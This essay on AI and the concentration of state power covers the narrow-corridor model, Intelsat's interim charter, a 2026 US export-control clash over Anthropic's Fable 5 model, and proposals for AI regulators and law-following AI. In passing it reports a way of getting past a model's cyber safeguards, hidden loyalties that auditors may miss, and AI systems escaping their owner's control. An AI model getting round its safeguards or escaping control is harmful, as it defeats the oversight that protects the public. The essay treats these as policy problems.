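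Perhaps no one will ever be that independent. Goldstein and Salib point out that no institution in history has had uncontested military and economic dominance over the world, and they see no obvious path to such dominance if AI develops in liberal democracies. Carvalho thinks the danger would shrink, though not disappear, if capable AI were cheap. The Chinese company DeepSeek made this look more likely in January 2025, when it released a strong reasoning model that anyone could download.

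These are good reasons not to expect a monopoly by default. But someone who wants to create one can take little reassurance from them, because succeeding would remove the competitors and cheap alternatives that make dominance unlikely.

### The narrow corridor

In *The Narrow Corridor* (2019), Acemoglu and Robinson approach sequencing differently. They argue that liberty depends on a balance between the state and society, meaning the people and groups outside government who can organise. A state that is much stronger than society can suppress everyone else. They call such a state a despotic Leviathan, after Thomas Hobbes's name for an all-powerful state. An absent Leviathan is a state too weak to keep order or protect people's rights. The corridor is the space between the two.

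A country stays in the corridor only if its state and society gain strength together. Suppose a government sets up an effective tax office. The people it taxes organise to demand better services and a say in the spending. The government hires more officials to provide the services, which gives newspapers and voters more to watch. If one side gains power much faster than the other can respond, the country leaves the corridor. The Foundation for American Innovation's *AI and Leviathan* (2023) quotes Acemoglu as saying, "You need this conflict to be balanced".

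England's history fits this model fairly well, since its kings and their subjects took turns strengthening the state and limiting it. "Consolidate first, constrain later" does not fit, because it would take a country out of the corridor on purpose and rely on a weakened society to bring it back. However, the model is loose enough that it is much easier to say afterwards that a country had left the corridor than to measure how close it is to the edge.

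*AGI, Governments, and Free Societies* (Bullock, Hammond and Krier, 2025) applies the model to AI and finds dangers on both sides. One is that AI would make the state too strong, partly by letting it enforce every rule. In 2022 Tesla had to recall driving software that rolled through stop signs, as human drivers often do at empty junctions. Police officers can ignore a harmless offence like this, but an automated system might punish every one it detected, and a government could monitor its critics just as closely.

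The other danger is that the state would lose authority to private holders of AI. People could use AI to hide money, create false identities or organise an insurgency. Companies also tend to adopt new technology faster than governments do, and constitutional limits often don't apply to them. In a 2023 essay, Hammond imagined a nearly perfect lie detector. The American constitution would protect a suspect who refused to take the test, but an employer could secretly run it on a recording of someone's face. For reasons like these, Hammond expected liberal governments to weaken relative to the rest of society.

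This second danger is the best reason to strengthen public control of AI, but a monopoly would not necessarily restore the balance. If a company held the monopoly, the country could face both dangers at once, a weak government and an overbearing private ruler. Carvalho suggests that a leading AI company could withhold its systems from a whole country, which would have an effect like a national strike.

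Technology has upset the balance between rulers and ordinary people before. Bullock and colleagues quote a study arguing that factory work made mass protest more likely and harder to suppress. Democracies adjusted in the early twentieth century, partly through social security and collective bargaining. Adjusting to AI may be harder, because AI could make rulers need ordinary people less, whereas the earlier technology made rulers need them more.

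### Using AI to watch the powerful

AI could also strengthen society. Bullock and colleagues suggest that it could audit governments and analyse their data in real time. An auditor who can now check only a sample of a ministry's contracts might be able to check all of them, and a citizen could get help challenging a decision without hiring an expensive lawyer.

Whether this happens depends on who uses the tools. Hammond describes research by the economists Nicola Mastrorocco and Edoardo Teso on the spread of railways and telegraphs in the United States between 1817 and 1905. These inventions helped the federal bureaucracy grow by making it easier for politicians to monitor distant officials. But citizens can monitor the people at the top only if somebody gives them access to the records.

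Somebody also has to act on what AI systems find. Bullock and colleagues report on a tax department that tested an AI system for detecting bogus firms. The system identified firms that inspectors confirmed did not exist, but the department followed up slowly and inconsistently because it had no clear procedure.

A monopoly would make this kind of oversight harder. Forethought warns that auditors may be unable to find secret loyalties if their own AI is weaker than that of the project they are examining. If there were only one advanced project, it would own the best tool for auditing itself. Boaz Barak, a computer scientist who works on AI safety, argues in Windows on Theory's *All Watched Over* (2026) that nobody should have a monopoly on intelligence, including the AI. He accepts that the risks are real but doubts that centralised means will lead to a decentralised future.

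### Generations and years

England took 473 years to get from Magna Carta to the settlement of 1688. Even Taiwan took 47 years to get from martial law to a direct presidential election. Kulveit and colleagues say the change in Taiwan and South Korea took two generations, and attribute a substantial part of it to the need for educated citizens.

In April 2025, Forethought reported that many researchers and industry leaders thought AI might plausibly surpass human experts within five or ten years. More than a year and a half has passed since then. Forethought also suggested that such a system could do a month's or even a year's thinking in a day. At that rate, each copy of the system could do 15 to 180 years of thinking during a six-month parliamentary inquiry, and a company might be able to run millions of copies.

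An AI that thinks quickly may still take over slowly, because robots, power stations and chip factories take time to build and some experiments can't be rushed. Drago and Laine expect robotics to slow the transformation of the physical world, and think that several countries or companies will probably keep competing. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises scenarios of gradual disempowerment, which it says assume that AI keeps progressing without interruption while people lose influence. An economic slump or a political revolt might interrupt both AI progress and the loss of influence.

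Slower progress would leave more time to set limits, but it would not make delay safe. As Taiwan and South Korea grew richer under authoritarian rule, their middle classes expanded and they needed more skilled workers, so waiting strengthened the public in some ways. With AI, the controller could replace more people each year, so those who remained would do less harm by refusing to cooperate. The public's bargaining power would then be greatest at the start, which is when it would have to hold back under "consolidate first, constrain later."

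### Impartial officials or obedient ones

The best evidence for building the state first concerns the quality of officials. Andersen and Doucette found that impartial officials helped democracies last, while control of territory had no clear effect. An AI monopoly would provide control without necessarily providing impartial administration.

Bullock and colleagues describe two ways a government could use highly capable AI. It could keep the kind of agency Weber described, with separate offices, defined duties, written records and rules that anyone can learn, and fill the posts with AI agents. Or it could replace the whole agency with one vast system that copied itself as needed. That might be faster, but without a deliberate effort to spread control, a handful of people could end up making all the decisions. Bullock and colleagues consider this perhaps the most important way government AI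 could harm people.

AI officials might well be more consistent than human ones, since they would not get tired or favour relatives. But consistency isn't enough to make an official impartial. The American tax authority uses simple software to start audits of people who claim a tax credit for low earners, because their returns are easy to check automatically. Bullock and colleagues say that this has contributed to the high audit rate among Black single mothers, while audits of the rich are harder to automate because their returns are complicated. More capable AI could correct the imbalance if the people in charge wanted it to.

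Prussia's officials could limit the king because they also felt loyal to the state. An AI workforce trained to carry out its director's wishes would have no such divided loyalty. It could keep excellent records, be free of corruption and cover the whole country without limiting what its director could do.

The usual reason for protecting officials from politicians would also be weaker. In Shefter's account, parties ruin a civil service by giving its jobs to their supporters. AI agents don't need jobs, and hiring them would not win votes. The controller could still reward supporters with computing power or early access to the best models, and could change the systems' instructions to favour them. Merit examinations would not prevent that. Preventing it would require people outside the project who could see the instructions and block changes, and they would need that power before the project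 could do without them.

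## Setting limits while power is being built

The founders of a powerful body can set its limits in the document that gives it power, as Parliament did with the Bank of England. The "consolidate first, constrain later" argument leaves out this option. Carothers's gradualism is also different, because it adds limits step by step to a ruler who already has power, whereas founders can set them while the new body still needs their money and consent.

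### Intelsat's temporary agreement

In the early 1960s the United States had a long lead in communications satellites, and in 1962 Congress created a private company, the Communications Satellite Corporation (Comsat), to make use of it. On 20 August 1964 the United States and a group of mostly Western allies signed interim agreements to jointly own a global satellite system through a consortium that became known as Intelsat. Members voted in proportion to their investment, and the negotiators based each country's investment on the international traffic they expected it to have. Comsat got 61 percent of the votes and also managed the system.

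Comsat could therefore block any decision, but it couldn't make the important ones alone. Those needed a total vote at least 12.5 percentage points larger than Comsat's share, so some of its partners had to agree. Countries that joined later could take up to 17 percent of the total, which would reduce every existing member's share in proportion. Comsat was therefore guaranteed at least 50.6 percent (61 × 0.83) for as long as the interim agreements lasted.

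The Europeans disliked American control but accepted it because it was temporary. Intelsat's governing committee had to recommend permanent arrangements by the start of 1969, and the members hoped to have them in force a year later. The conference opened in Washington in February 1969, and the talks lasted more than two years. The definitive agreements took effect on 12 February 1973, three years later than the members had hoped.

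| | Interim agreements (1964) | Definitive agreements (1973) |
|---|---|---|
| American vote | 61 percent at first, never below 50.6 percent | At most 40 percent |
| Basis for each country's share | Expected traffic | Actual use of the satellites |
| Power to block decisions | Comsat could block any decision alone | No member could hold out against all the others |
| Management | Comsat | Comsat for six years under contract, then Intelsat's own staff |

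By the mid-1980s the American share had fallen to about a quarter.

Forethought cites Intelsat as a precedent for an interim charter with a binding date for renegotiation. The members had to negotiate new terms but did not have to agree on them. The interim agreements would stay in force until the members replaced them, which they could hardly do without American consent. The United States could therefore have kept its majority by rejecting every proposal.

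The United States had good reasons to compromise. A telephone call by satellite needs a ground station at each end, and foreign governments controlled the stations abroad. The United States also wanted a single global system, but its partners were becoming able to build their own. In 1967 France and West Germany agreed to develop a communications satellite called Symphonie, and the following year the Soviet Union proposed a rival network. The United States would also give up little by compromising, since it would still be the largest member and American firms would still build most of the satellites. In terms of the worked example of the commitment problem, ruling within limits was worth nearly as much to the Americans as ruling without them, and refusing limits carried a real risk.

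### Whether an AI project would renegotiate

The country leading an AI project would probably need its partners less than a country leading a satellite telephone project. A satellite can't carry a call from New York to Paris unless someone in Paris connects it, but a data centre in Virginia could run AI that designs weapons or software without French cooperation.

Intelsat's smaller members also gained leverage over time, because their engineers learned more every year and their threat to go elsewhere became more credible. In an intelligence explosion, by contrast, the leading project's advantage would grow while its partners waited for the conference to open. More would also be at stake. The United States lost some influence over contracts and prices when it gave up its majority in Intelsat, whereas a majority on the board of a project with superintelligence might decide who governs the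 world.

Partners who supplied chips or chip-making machines would have some of the leverage that the Europeans had, but they would need to use it early. If a project was likely to depend on imported machines for about six years, a review in the third year would be far safer for them than one in the tenth.

They could also improve on Intelsat by changing what happens if the talks fail. Intelsat's old terms continued, which favoured the most powerful member. An AI charter could instead cancel the project's authority to train larger models if the members do not approve a permanent constitution by the deadline. Kornbluh (2026), in *Democracy needs a faster way to control AI*, recommends a similar device for AI regulators, with default rules that take effect when an agency misses a deadline. Congress has used such defaults for hazardous waste.

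A default still needs somebody to enforce it. If the project kept training, its members would have to withhold chips, cut off data centres on their own territory or persuade their staff to walk out. The clause would help them act together, because everyone would know that the project had broken its charter. But it would have little effect if the project no longer needed anything they could withhold.

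Intelsat is better evidence for setting limits at the start than for leaving them until later. Even in 1964, when the American lead was greatest, Comsat needed other members' votes to make the important decisions.

### The voluntary order and the compulsory letter

American policy in June 2026 was a much less orderly attempt to build power over AI. On 2 June President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which asked officials to design the voluntary 30-day review of new models. According to the order's text in the Federal Register (*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026), nothing in the section on advanced models authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

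That sentence protected companies less than it might have seemed to. The section created no licensing power, but the order left intact every power agencies had under other laws. Its general provisions also meant that nobody could use the order to enforce a right against the government in court.

On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of one model. Fable 5, for the public, had strong safeguards against misuse in cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a few trusted partners. Researchers at Amazon then found a way to get Fable to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code demonstrating an exploit. Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, writes that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, passed the findings to the Treasury Secretary, and a 24-hour scramble followed.

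On Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department requiring it to get a licence before giving either model to any foreign national anywhere in the world, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. It complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the letter gave no specific details of the security concern.

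The two sides disagreed sharply about how dangerous the flaw was. David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, said it enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon" and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied that the vulnerabilities were minor and already known. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reported that several weaker models, including a rival's, could find the same ones. Both sides had an interest in their own account, and the public had no neutral finding to compare them with.

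Negotiation ended the dispute. Anthropic trained a new filter that, by its own account, blocked Amazon's technique in over 99 percent of cases, though it also blocked harmless requests more often. The government let some American organisations use Mythos again on 26 June and lifted the controls on Fable on 30 June, and the public had access again the next day. According to Fortune (2026), Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the two weeks of joint work had ensured Fable's "alignment" with American interests. Anthropic promised the government earlier access to its most capable models, staff to help test them, and computing power for the government's own research.

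### An export without anything leaving the country

The Commerce Department relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 and its regulations. These let officials send a company an "is informed" letter, which privately tells it that it needs a licence, effective immediately. Officials had used such letters to stop sales of advanced chips to China, but never before to control access to an AI model.

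Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* describes several weaknesses in Commerce's legal argument. One rule that Commerce cited covers military-intelligence uses by people in a defined set of countries, such as Russia and China, but the letter covered nearly every foreigner. The letter also did not explain which military-intelligence uses the models made possible. Commerce also cited a power to set interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security, and that power fits better.

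The larger difficulty was whether Anthropic had exported anything. Handing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States can count as exporting it to that person's country. But Fable's users receive only its answers, while its weights and code stay on American servers. Regulators had earlier treated cloud computing as a service outside the export rules.

The government's best reply is probably that foreign laboratories can ask a model huge numbers of questions and train a copy on the answers, a method called distillation. Anthropic has itself accused Chinese companies of doing this. But the same regulations don't treat potential access to a technology as a release of it, and they exempt the compiled form of ordinary software even though a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it.

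In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) judged the legal framework plausible but thought it far from clear that remote use of a model is an export. In January the House of Representatives had passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that existing controls did not clearly cover it.

No court settled the question. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer, sued on 23 June but dropped the case after the government lifted the controls, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*. An emergency measure lasting three weeks or less can easily end before a court rules on it, and officials remain free to try it again.

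### Arbitrary power and missing expertise

Many observers concluded that the government had used its power arbitrarily. Froman, in *Myths, Fables, and Hard Truths About AI Governance*, wrote that policymakers now had "few if any constraints" on how far they could intervene in AI companies. The Commerce Department sent its letter without the usual review by other departments. S&P Global (2026) reported that Jeffrey Kessler, who runs export controls, told Congress in July that no such review was required. He also said companies now knew the government had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the path in the June order. That warning puts pressure on companies to comply with a system that is supposed to be voluntary.

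The history between Anthropic and the government made the letter look worse. Anthropic had tried to stop the Pentagon from using its models for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. In late February and early March, the government labelled the company a supply chain risk, ordered federal agencies to stop using its products and barred defence contractors from doing business with it. Rasser thinks an objective observer could reasonably suspect personal animosity. But Anthropic was not the only company under pressure, since Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, reported that the government also asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 to vetted partners.

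The earlier dispute shows that a court can still restrain the government. Anthropic sued in March, and Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked the Pentagon's measures against it. In her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), Lin called the government's record "slim". WNYC's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* suggests the ruling was a clear defeat for the Pentagon. The court could do this because it was independent of both sides and the government still obeyed it.

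Other critics drew a lesson more favorable to the state-first argument. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, argued in Hyperdimensional's *Leviathan Waking* that political officials had tried to answer a technical question with little time or technical context, and with a prejudice against the company. They had to judge how serious the flaw was and how it compared with flaws in other models. An experienced agency would have had staff whose job was to make such judgments.

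The government did have some expertise. Kessler said that the government makes its own assessments of advanced models, and pointed to a testing centre elsewhere in the Commerce Department. But Kornbluh puts the centre's budget at about $10 million a year, compared with the $2.1 billion that the Food and Drug Administration spends overseeing drugs. The June order did little to close the gap. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the order relied on existing funds and did not define the models it was meant to cover.

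A shortage of expertise also makes the government dependent on companies. In June it learned of the flaw from Amazon, an investor in Anthropic and one of its suppliers, and heard the rebuttal from Anthropic. If Anthropic now lends the government staff and computing power to examine its models, officials will be better informed but may be more reluctant to offend the company.

Both criticisms of the June episode are right, and they call for different remedies. Expert staff might have told Lutnick that the flaw was minor, but he could have sent the letter anyway. A right of appeal would have given Anthropic a hearing, but the judge would still have needed somebody competent to explain the evidence. In Mann's terms, the government showed plenty of despotic power over AI and rather little infrastructural power. One letter shut down two models within hours.

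The government should still be able to stop a dangerous model without first winning a lawsuit. If Sacks was right about the flaw, a delay of several months could have been disastrous. The temporary restraining order used in American courts is a useful precedent. A federal judge can issue one without hearing the other side, but it normally expires within 14 days unless the judge extends it for good reason. A law could let an AI regulator suspend a model immediately, then require the regulator to justify the suspension to a court within a similar time.

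Foreign governments also had reason to worry. Froman observed that the United States had shown it could cut foreigners off from the best models whenever it chose, and the letter made no exception for allies. A country invited to join an American-led AI project would therefore be unwise to rely on a promise of access unless it also had something the Americans needed, as Intelsat's members did.

### Amodei's blocking power

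Days before the letter arrived, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had proposed giving the government the power to block AI models. Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, compares advanced models to airliners, which have to pass safety tests before they carry passengers. Any model trained with more than a set amount of computing power would undergo tests by a qualified third party, which might be a government agency or a private organisation under government inspection. The tests would cover four risks:

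- cyberattacks
- biological weapons
- loss of human control over AI
- automated research that could speed up the other three

The government could stop or reverse a release only if the tests showed an unacceptable risk. The law would also include protections against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions. For example, it would forbid the president from banning a model because its maker had supported the other party, though it might not prevent this in practice.

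A short list of permitted reasons helps because a judge can check a decision against it. But officials can call almost anything a cyber risk, and the June letter was about cyberattacks, so the list would have made little difference unless someone outside the government could examine the evidence. Third-party testing helps with this, provided that the officials who want a particular answer can't choose or dismiss the testers.

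The four risks also leave out the one that matters most for consolidation, which is that a model could pass every test and still help its owner seize power. Amodei treats this risk separately and worries that neither governments nor companies can safely be fully entrusted with AI. He would ban the domestic use of fully autonomous weapons, and suggests giving a court or legal panel an off switch for those used elsewhere. He also proposes that anyone facing government action should have access to AI at least as capable as the AI the government uses against them. A small company fighting a shutdown order could then analyse the evidence about as well as the officials who wrote the order.

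Amodei runs a company that these rules would bind and that might prefer one predictable regulator to a hostile Commerce Secretary. That is a reason to look closely at the details, though the government soon used against him a cruder form of the power he was asking for.

### Ball and Fukuyama on a regulator

Ball wants Congress to pass a law that restrains both industry and government. He uses the FDA to show how a law can bind a regulator, though he does not want a copy of it for AI. The FDA can reject a drug only for reasons Congress has listed. It has to explain the problem in writing, and the company can appeal within the agency and then to the courts. So the drug company, which has the money and the motive to complain, can enforce the limits on its regulator.

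Ball thinks voters should decide political questions, such as how much risk of catastrophe to accept, and experts should decide technical ones, such as how severe a particular flaw is. Following the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield, he suggests leaving much of the technical work to competing private bodies under public supervision. A president would find several private bodies harder to control than one government office. But companies might choose whichever body was easiest to satisfy, so the public supervisor would need enough staff to notice when they did.

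These rules depend on a company that can sue. If the government merged the leading laboratories into its own project, the regulator and the project would both answer to the president, and no outside developer would have a reason to appeal. Congress would have to give the role of challenging the regulator to somebody else, such as an inspector general with technical staff, or to the project's foreign partners.

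Fukuyama's essay *We Need an AI Regulator*, published in the magazine Persuasion, reflects his long-standing concern for capable government. By the standard of his earlier work, the regulator would itself have to be subject to law. A reader commenting in Persuasion feared that it would not be, and warned that democracies might adopt authoritarian methods, such as centralised licensing and emergency executive decisions, to keep up with AI. The reader hoped for a government "fast enough to govern" the technology and accountable enough not to become a danger itself.

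Rasser wants Congress to create a security review agency with proper funding, safeguards against capture and emergency powers designed for AI. He expects opponents to object that the industry or the president's allies would take it over. He replies that this is already happening without an agency, since in June one company's unverified claims helped to shut down another's product. This is a strong reply to people who would prefer no agency, but it does not show that the safeguards would hold. A captured agency with strong powers could do more damage than officials improvising with export law.

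### Bills before Congress

Kornbluh surveys the range of proposals that members of Congress had made by late November 2026. Most would limit companies, and they differ in who would enforce the limits.

Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders propose a ban on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. The ban would most directly address the danger of one project outpacing everyone else. Enforcing it would require inspectors who could see a company's research as it happened, because outsiders may not notice a breach until the company is far ahead.

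A proposal from Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran would require the biggest AI companies to have a reliable switch for shutting down their most capable systems. The switch would help if a system escaped its owner's control, but it would not stop an owner from misusing an obedient system, because the owner would control the switch.

A bill from Representatives Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs goes further. Testers assigned by the government would check a model before its release and before a company used it widely in-house. The second check matters because a project seeking power might use its best model only internally. Developers would be liable for injuries they could reasonably have foreseen, so courts could enforce the law even if the regulator was timid. States could impose stricter rules.

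Senator Mark Kelly proposes that the national laboratories, health agencies and security services set hazard levels for AI, similar to the biosafety levels for laboratories that handle germs, and publish the standards within six months. The plan draws on expertise the government already has, but most of those bodies answer to the president.

An expert report commissioned by California Governor Gavin Newsom proposed that state-licensed auditors continuously monitor the largest AI laboratories, and that the state have the power to order a dangerous model shut down. A state is a useful check on a company with allies in the federal government, but it would be a much weaker check on a federal project, because American states generally cannot regulate the federal government's operations.

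Senator-elect Adam Hamilton favours an expert agency like the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. Kornbluh would give such an agency its own source of money, so that Congress could not cut off its funding. Making it independent of the president would be harder, because the Supreme Court has allowed presidents to fire the heads of most independent agencies at will. Kornbluh would therefore put specific duties and deadlines in the federal law itself and let state attorneys general enforce them. Citizens could also sue, as they can under environmental laws.

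Citizen suits are perhaps the best protection in these proposals against a regulator that does nothing. Environmental laws let people sue an agency for neglecting a duty Congress made mandatory, and the president can't fire the people who sue. But plaintiffs would have trouble suing over a classified project because they might never learn what it had done.

### Training AI to obey the law

If AI systems replace officials who might have refused an illegal order, another option is to build refusal into the systems. *Law-Following AI* (Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues, 2025) argues that AI agents in high-stakes settings, such as government, should comply strictly with core parts of constitutional and criminal law. They would serve the people they work for, but only within the law. O'Keefe and colleagues call agents that serve without this limit "AI henchmen".

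Suppose a president tells an AI agent to delete the records of a lost election. An agent trained this way would refuse, as a conscientious clerk would, and unlike the clerk it has no career or family for the president to threaten. The refusal comes before the harm is done, whereas a prosecution comes afterward and may never happen if the president stays in power.

In easy cases like this one, the design could work very well, but many abuses of power are less clear. A government's own lawyers may write an opinion that a new kind of surveillance is legal, and the agent would have to decide whether to accept it or wait for a judge. If the agent always accepts such opinions, the limit is weak. Letting it rely on its own reading of the constitution would give it a great deal of political power. Requiring it to follow court rulings, and to stop and ask in doubtful cases, seems safer than either,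 but gives up some of the speed that made the agent attractive.

Whoever controls an AI's training could remove its refusals, so outsiders have to enforce this limit too. Congress could bar agencies from using AI that has not passed a test of whether it obeys the law, and have examiners outside the executive branch repeat the test whenever the model changes. An administration would accept this much more readily while its offices are still staffed by people, who could refuse to install a system that failed.

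### Limits that arrive too late or miss the danger

People who write rules early have to guess what the danger will be. Amodei gives this as his reason for opposing heavy regulation in 2023 and 2024. Anthropic already thought AI might one day help make biological weapons or act dangerously on its own, but it did not know how to test for these risks or what form they would take. A detailed law could have required companies to report on the wrong things.

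Amodei has some evidence from Anthropic's own safety policy, a voluntary list of requirements for future models. He says that with such a list, unimportant requirements will very likely take up 95 percent of the effort, while some of the biggest risks turn out to be missing. Congress may take years to amend a law, whereas a company can rewrite its own policy in a week. Anthropic therefore supported laws that made developers disclose their safety procedures and report serious incidents, and Amodei did not call for binding tests until 2026, when he thought the risks had become clear.

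This approach has a drawback that he partly admits. He worries that policy is now at least a year behind the technology. Legislators who wait for clear evidence may get it from a disaster, or may find that the companies have become too influential to regulate. Scholars call this the Collingridge dilemma. A technology's effects are hard to foresee while it is easy to control, and by the time they are obvious, the technology is hard to control.

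The objection is stronger against technical rules, such as a fixed threshold of computing power or a list of tests, than against limits on the people in charge. Legislators don't need to predict what AI will be able to do in 2030 to make a regulator give written reasons, let a court overrule the regulator, or prevent any one person from changing the instructions of the government's AI systems. Experts can set the details of safety testing and update them every few months, within a law that changes slowly.

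Limits on the people in charge can become outdated too. A rule that three officials must approve a decision offers little protection if all three rely on the same AI system for advice. Amodei expects that much stricter controls may become necessary, perhaps soon, if AI comes to resemble weapons-grade nuclear material more than airliners. A law could prepare for stricter controls by tying each new power to a new check on it, which is how a country would stay in the narrow corridor. For example, Congress could withhold a regulator's power to halt training inside a laboratory until a court with its own technical staff is ready to hear the laboratory's appeal within days.
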